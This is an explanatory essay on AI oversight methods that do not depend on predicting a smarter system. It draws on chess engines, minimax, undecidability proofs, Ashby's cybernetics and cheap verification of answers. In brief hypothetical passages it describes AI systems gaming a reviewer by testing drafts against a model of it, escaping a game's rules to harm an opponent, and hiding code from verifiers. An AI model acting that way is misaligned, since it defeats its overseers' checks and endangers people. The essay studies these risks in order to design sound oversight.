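# Oversight methods that work without predicting what the overseen system will do

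## What it would mean to oversee a system without predicting it

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping it within bounds. The overseer can be a person or a program, and may be less capable than the system being overseen, as when engineers supervise a program that writes better code than they do. Some writers conclude that nobody can control an agent smarter than themselves, because control requires knowing what the agent will do and a weaker mind cannot know that about a stronger one. Researchers have nonetheless proposed methods intended to provide control without such foresight, including machine-checked proofs, debates between AI systems, and sandboxes (environments that isolate a running program from everything else). Whether these methods can do without prediction depends a good deal on what "prediction" means, and discussions of that question usually start with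 the example of a chess computer.

### The chess argument

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the history of computer chess in *Chess and Informatics*. A programmer who could have predicted each of Deep Blue's moves could have played those moves against Kasparov and done just as well. None of its programmers could play chess at that level, so none of them could have predicted every move. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes losing this ability to predict as a sacrifice that comes with building any superhuman chess player. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a superhuman mind and received a rejection letter saying that nobody could write it.

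A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person with paper and enough patience could work through Deep Blue's program line by line and arrive at its exact moves. That is correct, so the argument covers only predictions made without a machine's help and in time to be useful. An overseer with a second copy of the machine can get the moves early too, but has no better idea of where they lead. The argument also doesn't apply to games simple enough for people to play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, the example in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

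A network that learns to predict a chess engine imperfectly also gains playing strength. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in each position from ten million human games, then trained neural networks to predict those roughly 15 billion scores. Their largest network played whichever move had the highest predicted score, without searching through later moves. It earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the scores.

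Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network on Stockfish's chosen moves. It matched the engine's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary test positions. The match rate fell to 22.7% on the shuffled starting positions of the variant Chess960, though several opening moves are often about equally good, and to 2% on boards crowded with extra knights and rooks. An overseer who forecasts from a system's past behaviour should likewise expect the forecasts to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where they would be most useful.

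### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would steer the game towards positions it rated as winning, and they had good reason to think it would often reach them. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a system becomes more capable, the observer grows less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

A thought experiment in the same entry shows the difference between the two kinds of confidence. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the observer suspects the move is good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue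 is probably a blunder. The observer therefore predicts the result from a belief about how each player selects its moves, which the move probabilities don't include.

This situation is fairly common outside chess. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he is sure they will arrive. To be sure of that, he must believe his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the roads.

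Vinge's Principle applies the idea to design. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, whoever approves the design of a smarter system must do so without knowing exactly what it will later sense, compute or do. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position when they switched it on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to planning a drive to a new city. The traveller plans the route but not the individual steps, and trusts a future self to work out the rest. Theorists have found that trust hard to formalize. Standard decision theory assumes an agent who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and for such an agent, trusting its future self is the same as predicting what it will do.

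One response has been to look for proofs. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied agents that approve their successors by formal proof, in work summarised in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). More recently, Amin proposed in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs which rewrite themselves should have to attach a proof to each change. If a proof shows that a property holds on every later run, no one has to predict any particular run.

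### The claim that control requires prediction

People could be confident about Deep Blue's results because they were confident about its aim, which its programmers had built into the search. In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone will have that kind of knowledge about advanced AI. They argue that to keep a system within a set of acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives, someone must first be able to tell whether its behaviour will lead to one of them. They therefore consider prediction a more basic problem than giving the system good values. They grant that nobody needs to predict every output, since that would defeat the purpose of having the system.

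They deny that knowing a system's goals removes the need to predict its behavior. If a "goal" is merely a summary of what a system tends to do, then knowing the goal already requires the prediction. If the system acquired its goal in training, it may have acquired the wrong one. For example, a robot trained to find the red square in a maze might have learned to value red floors, and would start painting floors if it had red paint. Hard-wiring the goal would solve the problem, but engineers do not know how to build capable systems that way.

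They then argue that predicting with certainty is impossible. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. A safety test for the system would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run the test on itself and learn the result early. Because this contradicts the assumption, they conclude that no such test can exist. In their words, "complex thought cannot be predicted by simple means". They limit the conclusion to certainty, because people predict their own choices with high probability all the time. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has published a proof of unpredictability, is less guarded. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his position, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

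The strongest form of the claim, then, is that any guarantee about a smarter system must rest on a forecast of its reasoning, and that no such forecast can be certain. The argument from self-prediction does not show that a guarantee needs such a forecast. A prisoner who has examined the door of a sound cell can be certain he will spend the night there without knowing what he will decide about escaping. Because a safety test of this type gives a system no information about how its deliberation will end, the system cannot use it to cut its own thinking short, and the contradiction never arises. The jailer still has to make predictions about the door and what prisoners can do to it, but not about what anyone will decide.

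### Four things "prediction" can mean

Action prediction is knowing in advance which action or answer a system will produce. A barista who starts making a regular's coffee before she orders is relying on action prediction. By the chess argument, action prediction is impossible for a stronger player in a complicated game.

Consequence prediction means knowing what an action would do if someone carried it out, or what an answer would do if someone believed it. A pharmacist doesn't need to predict what the doctor will prescribe, because she already has the prescription, but she does need to know what that dose will do to a patient who already takes something else. Seeing an action does not always help an overseer predict its consequences. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people of the eleventh century, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house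 because they lack the physics. An overseer could likewise read a whole plan and approve it without understanding what it was for.

An incentive assumption is a belief about what the system will try to achieve. A landlord who takes a deposit assumes the tenant would like the money back. The landlord does not have to predict how the tenant will treat the carpet from day to day, but the deposit fails if the tenant does not care about the money.

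A capability bound is a belief about what the system cannot do. Parents who keep medicine on a high shelf estimate how high their toddler can reach without predicting what she will do. Such bounds can hold against opponents far stronger than the person relying on them. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes playing Stockfish with the engine's queen removed from the start, which gave titotal 39 points of material against 30. Titotal planned to trade pieces at every opportunity, because the same lead matters more when fewer pieces remain. Once the bishops and knights are gone, for example, the material is 27 against 18. Stockfish repeatedly trapped pieces in ways titotal had not foreseen, but it still lost.

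The margin turned out to be narrow. Titotal won two games out of four when the engine played without two bishops, a six-point handicap, but lost about twenty in a row when it played without a rook, a five-point handicap. Nobody could have worked out that boundary from the rules of chess, and an overseer who relies on a capability bound has to find it before the system does. Deep Blue's programmers had an easier task, because they could expect victory if they knew the machine had at least a certain strength, whereas an overseer needs to know that the system has at most a certain strength.

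### Guarantees that hold whatever the other side does

A worst-case guarantee holds for every behaviour in a stated set, so nobody needs to know which behaviour will occur. The simplest example is the game of matching pennies, which Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) work through in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*. Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny at the same moment. If the sides match, Alice takes Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob takes hers. If Alice shows tails with probability p, Bob's average gain per round is 1 − 2p when he shows tails and 2p − 1 when he shows heads. If p is not one half, one of these is positive, and Bob can profit by showing that side every time. If p is one half, his average gain is zero whichever side he shows.

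Alice can toss a fair coin and show whatever comes up. Each toss is independent of the ones before it, so she will win half the rounds on average, whether Bob always shows heads or analyses her last thousand tosses. In a hundred rounds she should expect fifty wins, give or take five or so. People who rely on their own sense of randomness do worse. In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that uses patterns in a person's earlier choices to guess whether they will push a lever left or right. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) calls the game very difficult to beat.

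Tossing a coin lets Alice avoid loss with little effort, but it also limits her to winning half the rounds, even against a Bob who shows heads every time. To do better she must find the pattern in his play and predict his moves. That can take arbitrarily much effort, and Pavlovic and colleagues stress the difficulty. For example, Bob might write out the binary numbers in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) and play their digits. Over a long game, heads, tails and every short run of the two come up as often as in fair tosses, so counting frequencies doesn't reveal the pattern, though anyone who spots the rule can forecast every move.

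John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a safe level of this sort exists in every two-player game with finitely many moves in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This is the minimax theorem. Write A for the table of payoffs to player I, x for the probabilities with which she picks her moves, and y for the probabilities with which player II picks his. Her average gain is xᵀAy, and there is a number V, the value of the game, such that

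max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = V = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

In a two-player zero-sum game, player I can choose the strategy whose worst case is best for her. Karlin and Peres (2015) call this a safety strategy in *Game Theory, Alive*, and it earns her at least V, the value of the game, on average "no matter how II plays". Player II can likewise choose a strategy that holds her average to at most V, so no strategy could guarantee her more. In matching pennies, V is zero.

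Uneven odds sometimes work better than a fair coin toss. In another of their games, one player hides either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is in it. If she picks by a fair toss, he can limit her to half a gold coin on average by always using his left hand. If she picks left two times in three, she averages two thirds of a coin whichever hand he uses. She can work out these odds only because she knows what each hand might hold.

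Alice, likewise, doesn't need an opinion about what Bob wants or how clever he is. She needs to know the rules, the payoffs, and that Bob cannot see her coin before he chooses. The last is a bound on Bob's capabilities, and if he can see the coin, he wins every round. The rules are just as easy to take for granted. In an Arbital example, a tic-tac-toe program turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent. Knowing the perfect strategy guarantees the human at least a draw against any moves on the board, but doesn't protect against the bystander. Listing the possible moves therefore involves predicting how harm could occur.

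V is also not guaranteed to be a good result, and the player may not be able to find the strategy that secures it. Chess has a value too, but this didn't help Kasparov, who didn't know the strategy that secures it. For an overseer, a worst-case guarantee is useful only if every behaviour left open to the system has a tolerable outcome.

### Provers, verifiers and what they rest on

Several oversight methods divide the work between a prover and a verifier. The prover is powerful and untrusted, and it argues for a claim, such as that its answer is right. The verifier is weaker and decides whether to accept the claim. The specification states exactly what an answer or action must satisfy for the verifier to accept it.

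Suppose a school asks a program for a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once and no room holds two classes at once. These two conditions are the specification, the program is the prover, and a clerk who checks the finished timetable is the verifier. The clerk does not have to predict which timetable the program will produce or work out how the program found it, and checking a timetable is usually much less work than composing one. The school, however, had to think ahead about consequences when it wrote the specification, because the clerk will pass any timetable that meets both conditions, even one that gives nobody time for lunch.

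The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the clerk's checking, the specification, and the lists of staff and rooms. It does not include the program, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how clever or hostile the program is. But if the staff list is out of date, even a careful clerk will approve a timetable that assigns a class to a teacher who has left.

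## Theorems said to show that control requires prediction

Several writers have tried to replace the chess argument, which is an analogy, with a proof. Some start from the definition of superintelligence, and others from the theory of computation or from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Most of the mathematics is sound, but it is hard to draw a conclusion about control from the theorems.

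### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His short proof argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

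The proof assumes that whoever can predict a decision can also make it, and that agents who make the same decisions are equally smart. If both are true, no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Someone might still predict most of them, or the few that matter. An amateur watching Stockfish will fail to predict most of its moves, but will usually be right when they predict that it will recapture a queen. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the proof as not rigorous and grant that it allows imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use. They leave open how much predictability would be sufficient.

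Yampolskiy also concedes that people can often predict what a system will achieve without knowing the steps, much as they predict physical processes without tracking individual atoms. He still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. That conclusion requires another premise, that a system is safe only if someone can predict each of its decisions, and he doesn't argue for it.

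One would expect to find the missing step in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy 2020). The paper distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car and the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because the passenger could use a workout.

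Yampolskiy's formal argument concerns explicit control. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. This shows that no agent can follow every order, because some orders contradict themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to humans, and even to a person's control over himself. A sergeant can still command a platoon even though its soldiers couldn't follow the order "Disobey!". Yampolskiy argues only informally against delegated control, on the grounds that people would have given their control away, and he treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between explicit and delegated control.

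That paper lists unpredictability as one of many pieces of evidence. Yampolskiy repeats the 2019 proof but does not derive uncontrollability from it. He comes closest when he remarks that people can't model superintelligent systems, "which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control". The argument therefore depends on the theorems, discussed below, of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics.

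Other writers assume that control requires prediction. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as including the ability to fully predict an AI's actions. Under that definition, an unpredictable AI can't be completely controlled, but this doesn't apply to control that doesn't involve full prediction. In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt cites Yampolskiy and concludes that AI will be "inscrutable, and thus uncontrollable".

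Yampolskiy's comparison with a perpetual motion machine rests on a different premise. *Why They Disagree* reports that he thinks guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. That would be true if the whole AI were part of the trusted base. If the guarantee instead depends on a small checker, only the checker and its specification have to be free of errors, provided the AI can't get around them. He also argues that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code in its environment, where whoever verified the original would never see them. An overseer who relies on inspecting code must rule this out, which requires a capability bound.

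### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case of it correctly in finite time. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that recognising a harmful AI is undecidable too.

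"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" divides containment between two procedures. Harm(R, D) must decide whether running the program R on the input D, which may be the state of the whole world, will harm humans. Control(R, D) must block R if it will do harm and allow it otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can carry out any computation a computer can, and that its language includes an instruction that harms humans in finite time.

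For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then executes the harmful instruction. The new program harms humans if and only if T halts on I. Anyone with a working version of Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a more direct construction. Suppose V is a verifier that reads any program's code and always answers correctly, either "safe" or "unsafe". A programmer can then write a program P that works as follows:

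1. P makes a copy of its own code and runs V on it.
2. If V answers "safe", P does something unsafe.
3. If V answers "unsafe", P does only safe things.

Either answer is wrong, so V can't exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that any list of real numbers leaves some out. Cantor built a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal.

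Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes, for instance, that it is easy to decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

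### Refusing whatever cannot be verified

These theorems show that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. An overseer can instead approve only the programs it can prove safe and refuse all the others, including any still undecided when time runs out.

Suppose this overseer meets the program P, which misbehaves only if the check approves it. A check that never approves an unsafe program can't approve P, so P never misbehaves. The overseer has therefore refused a harmless program, which makes it somewhat less useful but no less safe. Undecidability guarantees that every overseer of this kind will refuse some harmless programs, but it doesn't show that anyone needs those programs. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this strategy by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever there is no reason to predict harm.

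A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in individual cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting, and no general method can recognise one. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would never halt but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge determined whether each five-state machine halts, with a proof that a computer checked.

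Melo and colleagues conclude from their theorem that engineers should build AI systems out of parts already proved to have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. Alternatively, a judge function can check each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default. This filter works for any model that always halts. An ordinary neural network always does, because each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, but a program that calls the network in a loop may run forever unless someone limits the number of steps. The filter requires no action prediction, but writing the judge function requires consequence prediction. Melo and colleagues call writing this function the main difficulty in practice.

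Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that restricting the class of programs would be useless for superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics and climate change call for machines that can run any computation and take in the state of the world. However, a language that can express every computation can also express many programs that people can verify. Perhaps no verifiable program is good enough to stop an epidemic, but that is a conjecture, and the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't settle it.

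Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem covers only arbitrary programs, but he expects that people will end up with one. He notes that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading machine-learning conference might attend its safety workshop. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have at most a 9% chance of building the first general AI. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will refuse arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show that refusing them wouldn't work.

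Gumbau Mezquita grants that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that systems that rewrite themselves pose a further problem. No algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether its next version will be safe too. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after a change, so the same reply applies here. The overseer can refuse any change that comes without a proof that the system will remain safe. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such safeguards as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

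Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another only postpones the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself have to be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. This assumes that a supervisor must be as versatile as the system it supervises, but a clerk can check a school timetable without being able to compose one.

### Outguessing a smaller agent

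Some writers on AI use "diagonalization" for a kind of contest between agents. In *Diagonalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, habryka (2025) imagines a larger agent that can predict with little effort everything a smaller one will do. The larger agent can try each of its possible actions on its model of the smaller agent, then choose whichever turns out best. According to habryka, only one agent in such a pair can predict the other, because two agents who predicted each other perfectly would be caught in an infinite regress. The best the smaller agent can do is play minimax, as Alice does in matching pennies.

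A reader objected in the comments that there is a contradiction only if one agent sets out to do the opposite of what the other predicts. Otherwise, two agents can reason about each other without any regress. In the same way, a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither has to be larger than the other. So a larger agent isn't unpredictable merely because of its size. To defeat a prediction, it must learn what the prediction is and have a reason to act against it.

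An overseer who relies on personal judgment should still worry about the larger agent's method. A system with a good model of its reviewer could draft a thousand reports, test them on that model, and submit the one most likely to win approval. Testing answers in advance doesn't help a system cheat a sound check, because every answer that passes satisfies the specification.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

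In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked how well a regulator can hold something steady against disturbances. Suppose the weather cools a greenhouse by 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees on a given night, and the grower's heater is either off or adds 10 degrees.

| Cooling overnight | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | on target | 10° too warm |
| 5° | 5° too cold | 5° too warm |
| 10° | 10° too cold | on target |
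| 15° | 15° too cold | 5° too cold |

No result appears twice in the same column, which reflects the law's main assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Each heater setting can therefore produce a given temperature on only one of the four kinds of night. With two settings, the grower can bring at most two kinds of night to the same temperature, so there must be at least 4/2 = 2 different outcomes. The grower can achieve this minimum by using the heater only on the two colder kinds of night, when the greenhouse would otherwise be 10 or 15 degrees too cold. The greenhouse will then always be either on target or 5 degrees too cold. The grower would need four settings to hit the target every night.

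The general form uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If n possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. Once the response is known, the outcome reveals the disturbance, so H(E|R) = H(D|R), where the bar means "given". Learning R can't increase the average uncertainty about E, and it can reduce the uncertainty about D by at most H(R). It follows that

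H(E) ≥ H(E|R) = H(D|R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If the four kinds of night are equally likely, H(D) is two bits. The heater supplies one bit, so at least one bit of variation is left in the temperature.

With a superintelligence as the disturbance and a person as the regulator, the inequality looks discouraging because the AI can do vastly more things than the person has responses for, but an overseer can also reduce H(D). Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which makes bites and blows harmless without the tortoise responding to each one. If the grower insulates the greenhouse so that only 0 or 5 degrees of cooling get through, a heater that is either off or adds 5 degrees will hit the target every night. With perfect insulation, the grower needs no heater. Similarly, an overseer who lets a system answer only yes or no has two outputs to deal with, however much thinking produced them. This works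 only if the system has no other way to affect the outside world, so the approach replaces predicting the system's actions with bounding its capabilities.

The law also assumes that no single response can bring different disturbances to the same outcome, but some responses do. A circuit breaker cuts the power whatever caused the surge. In Ashby's table, it would be a column with the same entry in every row. The law also counts outcomes without distinguishing good from bad. If the tomatoes do equally well at 5 degrees below target, the remaining bit of variation does no harm.

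Ashby did identify a limit that matters to overseers who correct mistakes after the fact. Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Ashby considers a regulator that detects disturbances only through the error it is meant to eliminate. If it succeeded completely, the error would always be zero and the regulator would have nothing to act on. A thermostat of this kind has to let the temperature drift a little, and an overseer who works the same way has to accept some errors.

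### What a good regulator is a model of

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that the best and simplest regulator is "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning it mirrors the system part for part. If so, an overseer would apparently have to contain a model of the AI, but what they proved is weaker than what they claimed.

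In the proof, the system is in some state S, the regulator chooses a response R, and the two together determine an outcome. A regulator is best if it minimises the entropy of the outcome. If a regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. So all the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome, and all but one are unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

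In the theorem, "model" means only this rule assigning a response to each state. The grower's rule is a model of the weather in this sense, although it only separates milder nights from colder ones. A rule that gives the same response in every state also qualifies, so a locked door can be a model of the prisoner behind it. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the theorem concerns only optimal control, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

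In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out to prove a result about models in a fuller sense. His regulator receives only some data X about the system's state S, and must choose what to store in a memory M before it receives its task, Y. It then chooses its response based on M and Y. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in P(S|X), the probability of each state given the data, would change the best response to at least one of them. Then M must preserve the entire distribution.

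That is a model in the ordinary sense, but only a regulator with a wide range of possible tasks has to have one. The clerk who checks timetables for clashes always has the same task, and so doesn't need one. S also needs to include only what affects the outcome. For the clerk, S is the timetable and doesn't include the program that wrote it.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent that senses and acts on its environment succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them as new input arrives. The observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this result to explain artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model of anything.

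In their theorem, the agent models its surroundings. If the AI is the agent, the theorem concerns the AI's beliefs about the world and gives the overseer no model of the AI. If the overseer is the agent, the AI is part of the surroundings, and the overseer may need to believe very little about the AI.

### What past behaviour reveals about new conditions

An overseer who does want to predict a system's actions will usually have to rely on its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate the limits of such prediction under favourable assumptions. They assume that an AI chooses the action its internal model of cause and effect ranks highest, and that this model assigns the correct probabilities in familiar conditions.

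In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer has complete statistics on how patients respond to each. About 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the existing statistics exactly. In the first, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. However long the observer watches the AI treat the original patients, they can't learn which model it uses, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

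Sometimes an observer can at least rule an action out. In the simplest case, where treatment either succeeds or fails and the new drug fixes blood pressure at level z, their condition for ruling out treatment b because treatment a is sure to look better comes to

Pₐ(z, success) + P_b(z, failure) > 1.

The first term is the share of patients on treatment a who had blood pressure z and recovered. The second is the share on treatment b who had blood pressure z and did not recover. For treatments 1 and 0, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Because only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure, the sum could not have exceeded 0.8. An observer can rule something out this way only if the new condition was already common.

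Data from several different environments improve the prediction. If the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how it has changed, past behaviour rules out no actions. The calculation also assumes that the AI is pursuing the outcome the observer measures. If it has learned to pursue a substitute instead, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, the observer again can't rule anything out. When the method does rule out an unsafe action, Bellot and colleagues regard this as an important safety guarantee, and the observer doesn't need to know which of the remaining actions the AI will take.

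The hospital could stop trying to predict the AI and have a doctor review each recommendation. The doctor would then need to predict the consequences of each recommendation, and the old statistics don't help with that either, because either causal model might be true of the patients. A trial among people taking the second drug would show the doctor which treatment works, even if nobody knew which one the AI would have chosen.

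## When checking an answer costs less than finding it

Some answers are easy to check once someone proposes them. At a meeting in New York in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2⁶⁷ − 1, so that number is not prime. According to a well-known story, Cole later said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. His audience could check the multiplication in under an hour, without trusting Cole or knowing how he had found the factors.

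### Certificates and the class NP

Cole's factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require, use certificates to define a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if some verifier program meets three conditions:

1. If the answer is yes, at least one certificate makes the verifier accept.
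2. If the answer is no, the verifier rejects every certificate.
3. The verifier runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube.

The usual example is 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. A satisfying choice is the certificate, and the verifier can check it by reading through the list once. Without a certificate, the obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ choices, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰.

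The second condition is a worst-case guarantee, because it covers every certificate that any prover could write.

The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the verifier can compute the answer without using the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it. This unsolved problem is called P versus NP.

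### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the multiplication of two matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method finds each entry in the product AB by multiplying a row of A and a column of B number by number and adding up the results. If the matrices have n rows and n columns, that takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in all.

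Suppose a prover supplies a matrix C and says that it equals AB. The verifier can test this claim without multiplying one matrix by another. It tosses n coins to get a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by r, and accepts if the two final lists agree.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. If the coin flips give r = (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects C. If they give r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error.

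A single round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. If the product is wrong, the table of errors D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The verifier detects the error if row i of Dr is not zero. After the verifier has tossed every coin except the jth, the last coin either adds d to that row's total or adds nothing. The two possible totals differ by d, so at most one of them is zero, and the verifier detects the error with probability at least 1/2.

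For n = 1,000, a round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 3 million multiplications of numbers. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Twenty independent rounds take about 60 million, and the chance that all of them miss a wrong product is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

The bound holds for every wrong matrix C, whether a faulty chip produced it or a superintelligence chose its errors carefully. The prover must commit to C before the verifier tosses the coins that determine r. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C without being caught. The guarantee therefore assumes that the prover can't see or influence the coins, a capability bound much like the one that protects Alice in matching pennies. The trusted base also includes the verifier's arithmetic, which must be exact because rounding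 errors could make a correct product fail.

### Why finding the product must cost more

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n×n matrices in about n^2.81 operations, which is faster than the schoolbook method, and by 2024 others had brought the power down to about 2.371. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be less than 2, since a method has to write down n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, in which case finding a product would take barely more operations than checking one.

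In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the proof that works over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

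The proof of the lower bound starts from the assumption that some method beats 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that using that method repeatedly would shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually fall below a minimum size that OpenAI established separately, which is a contradiction.

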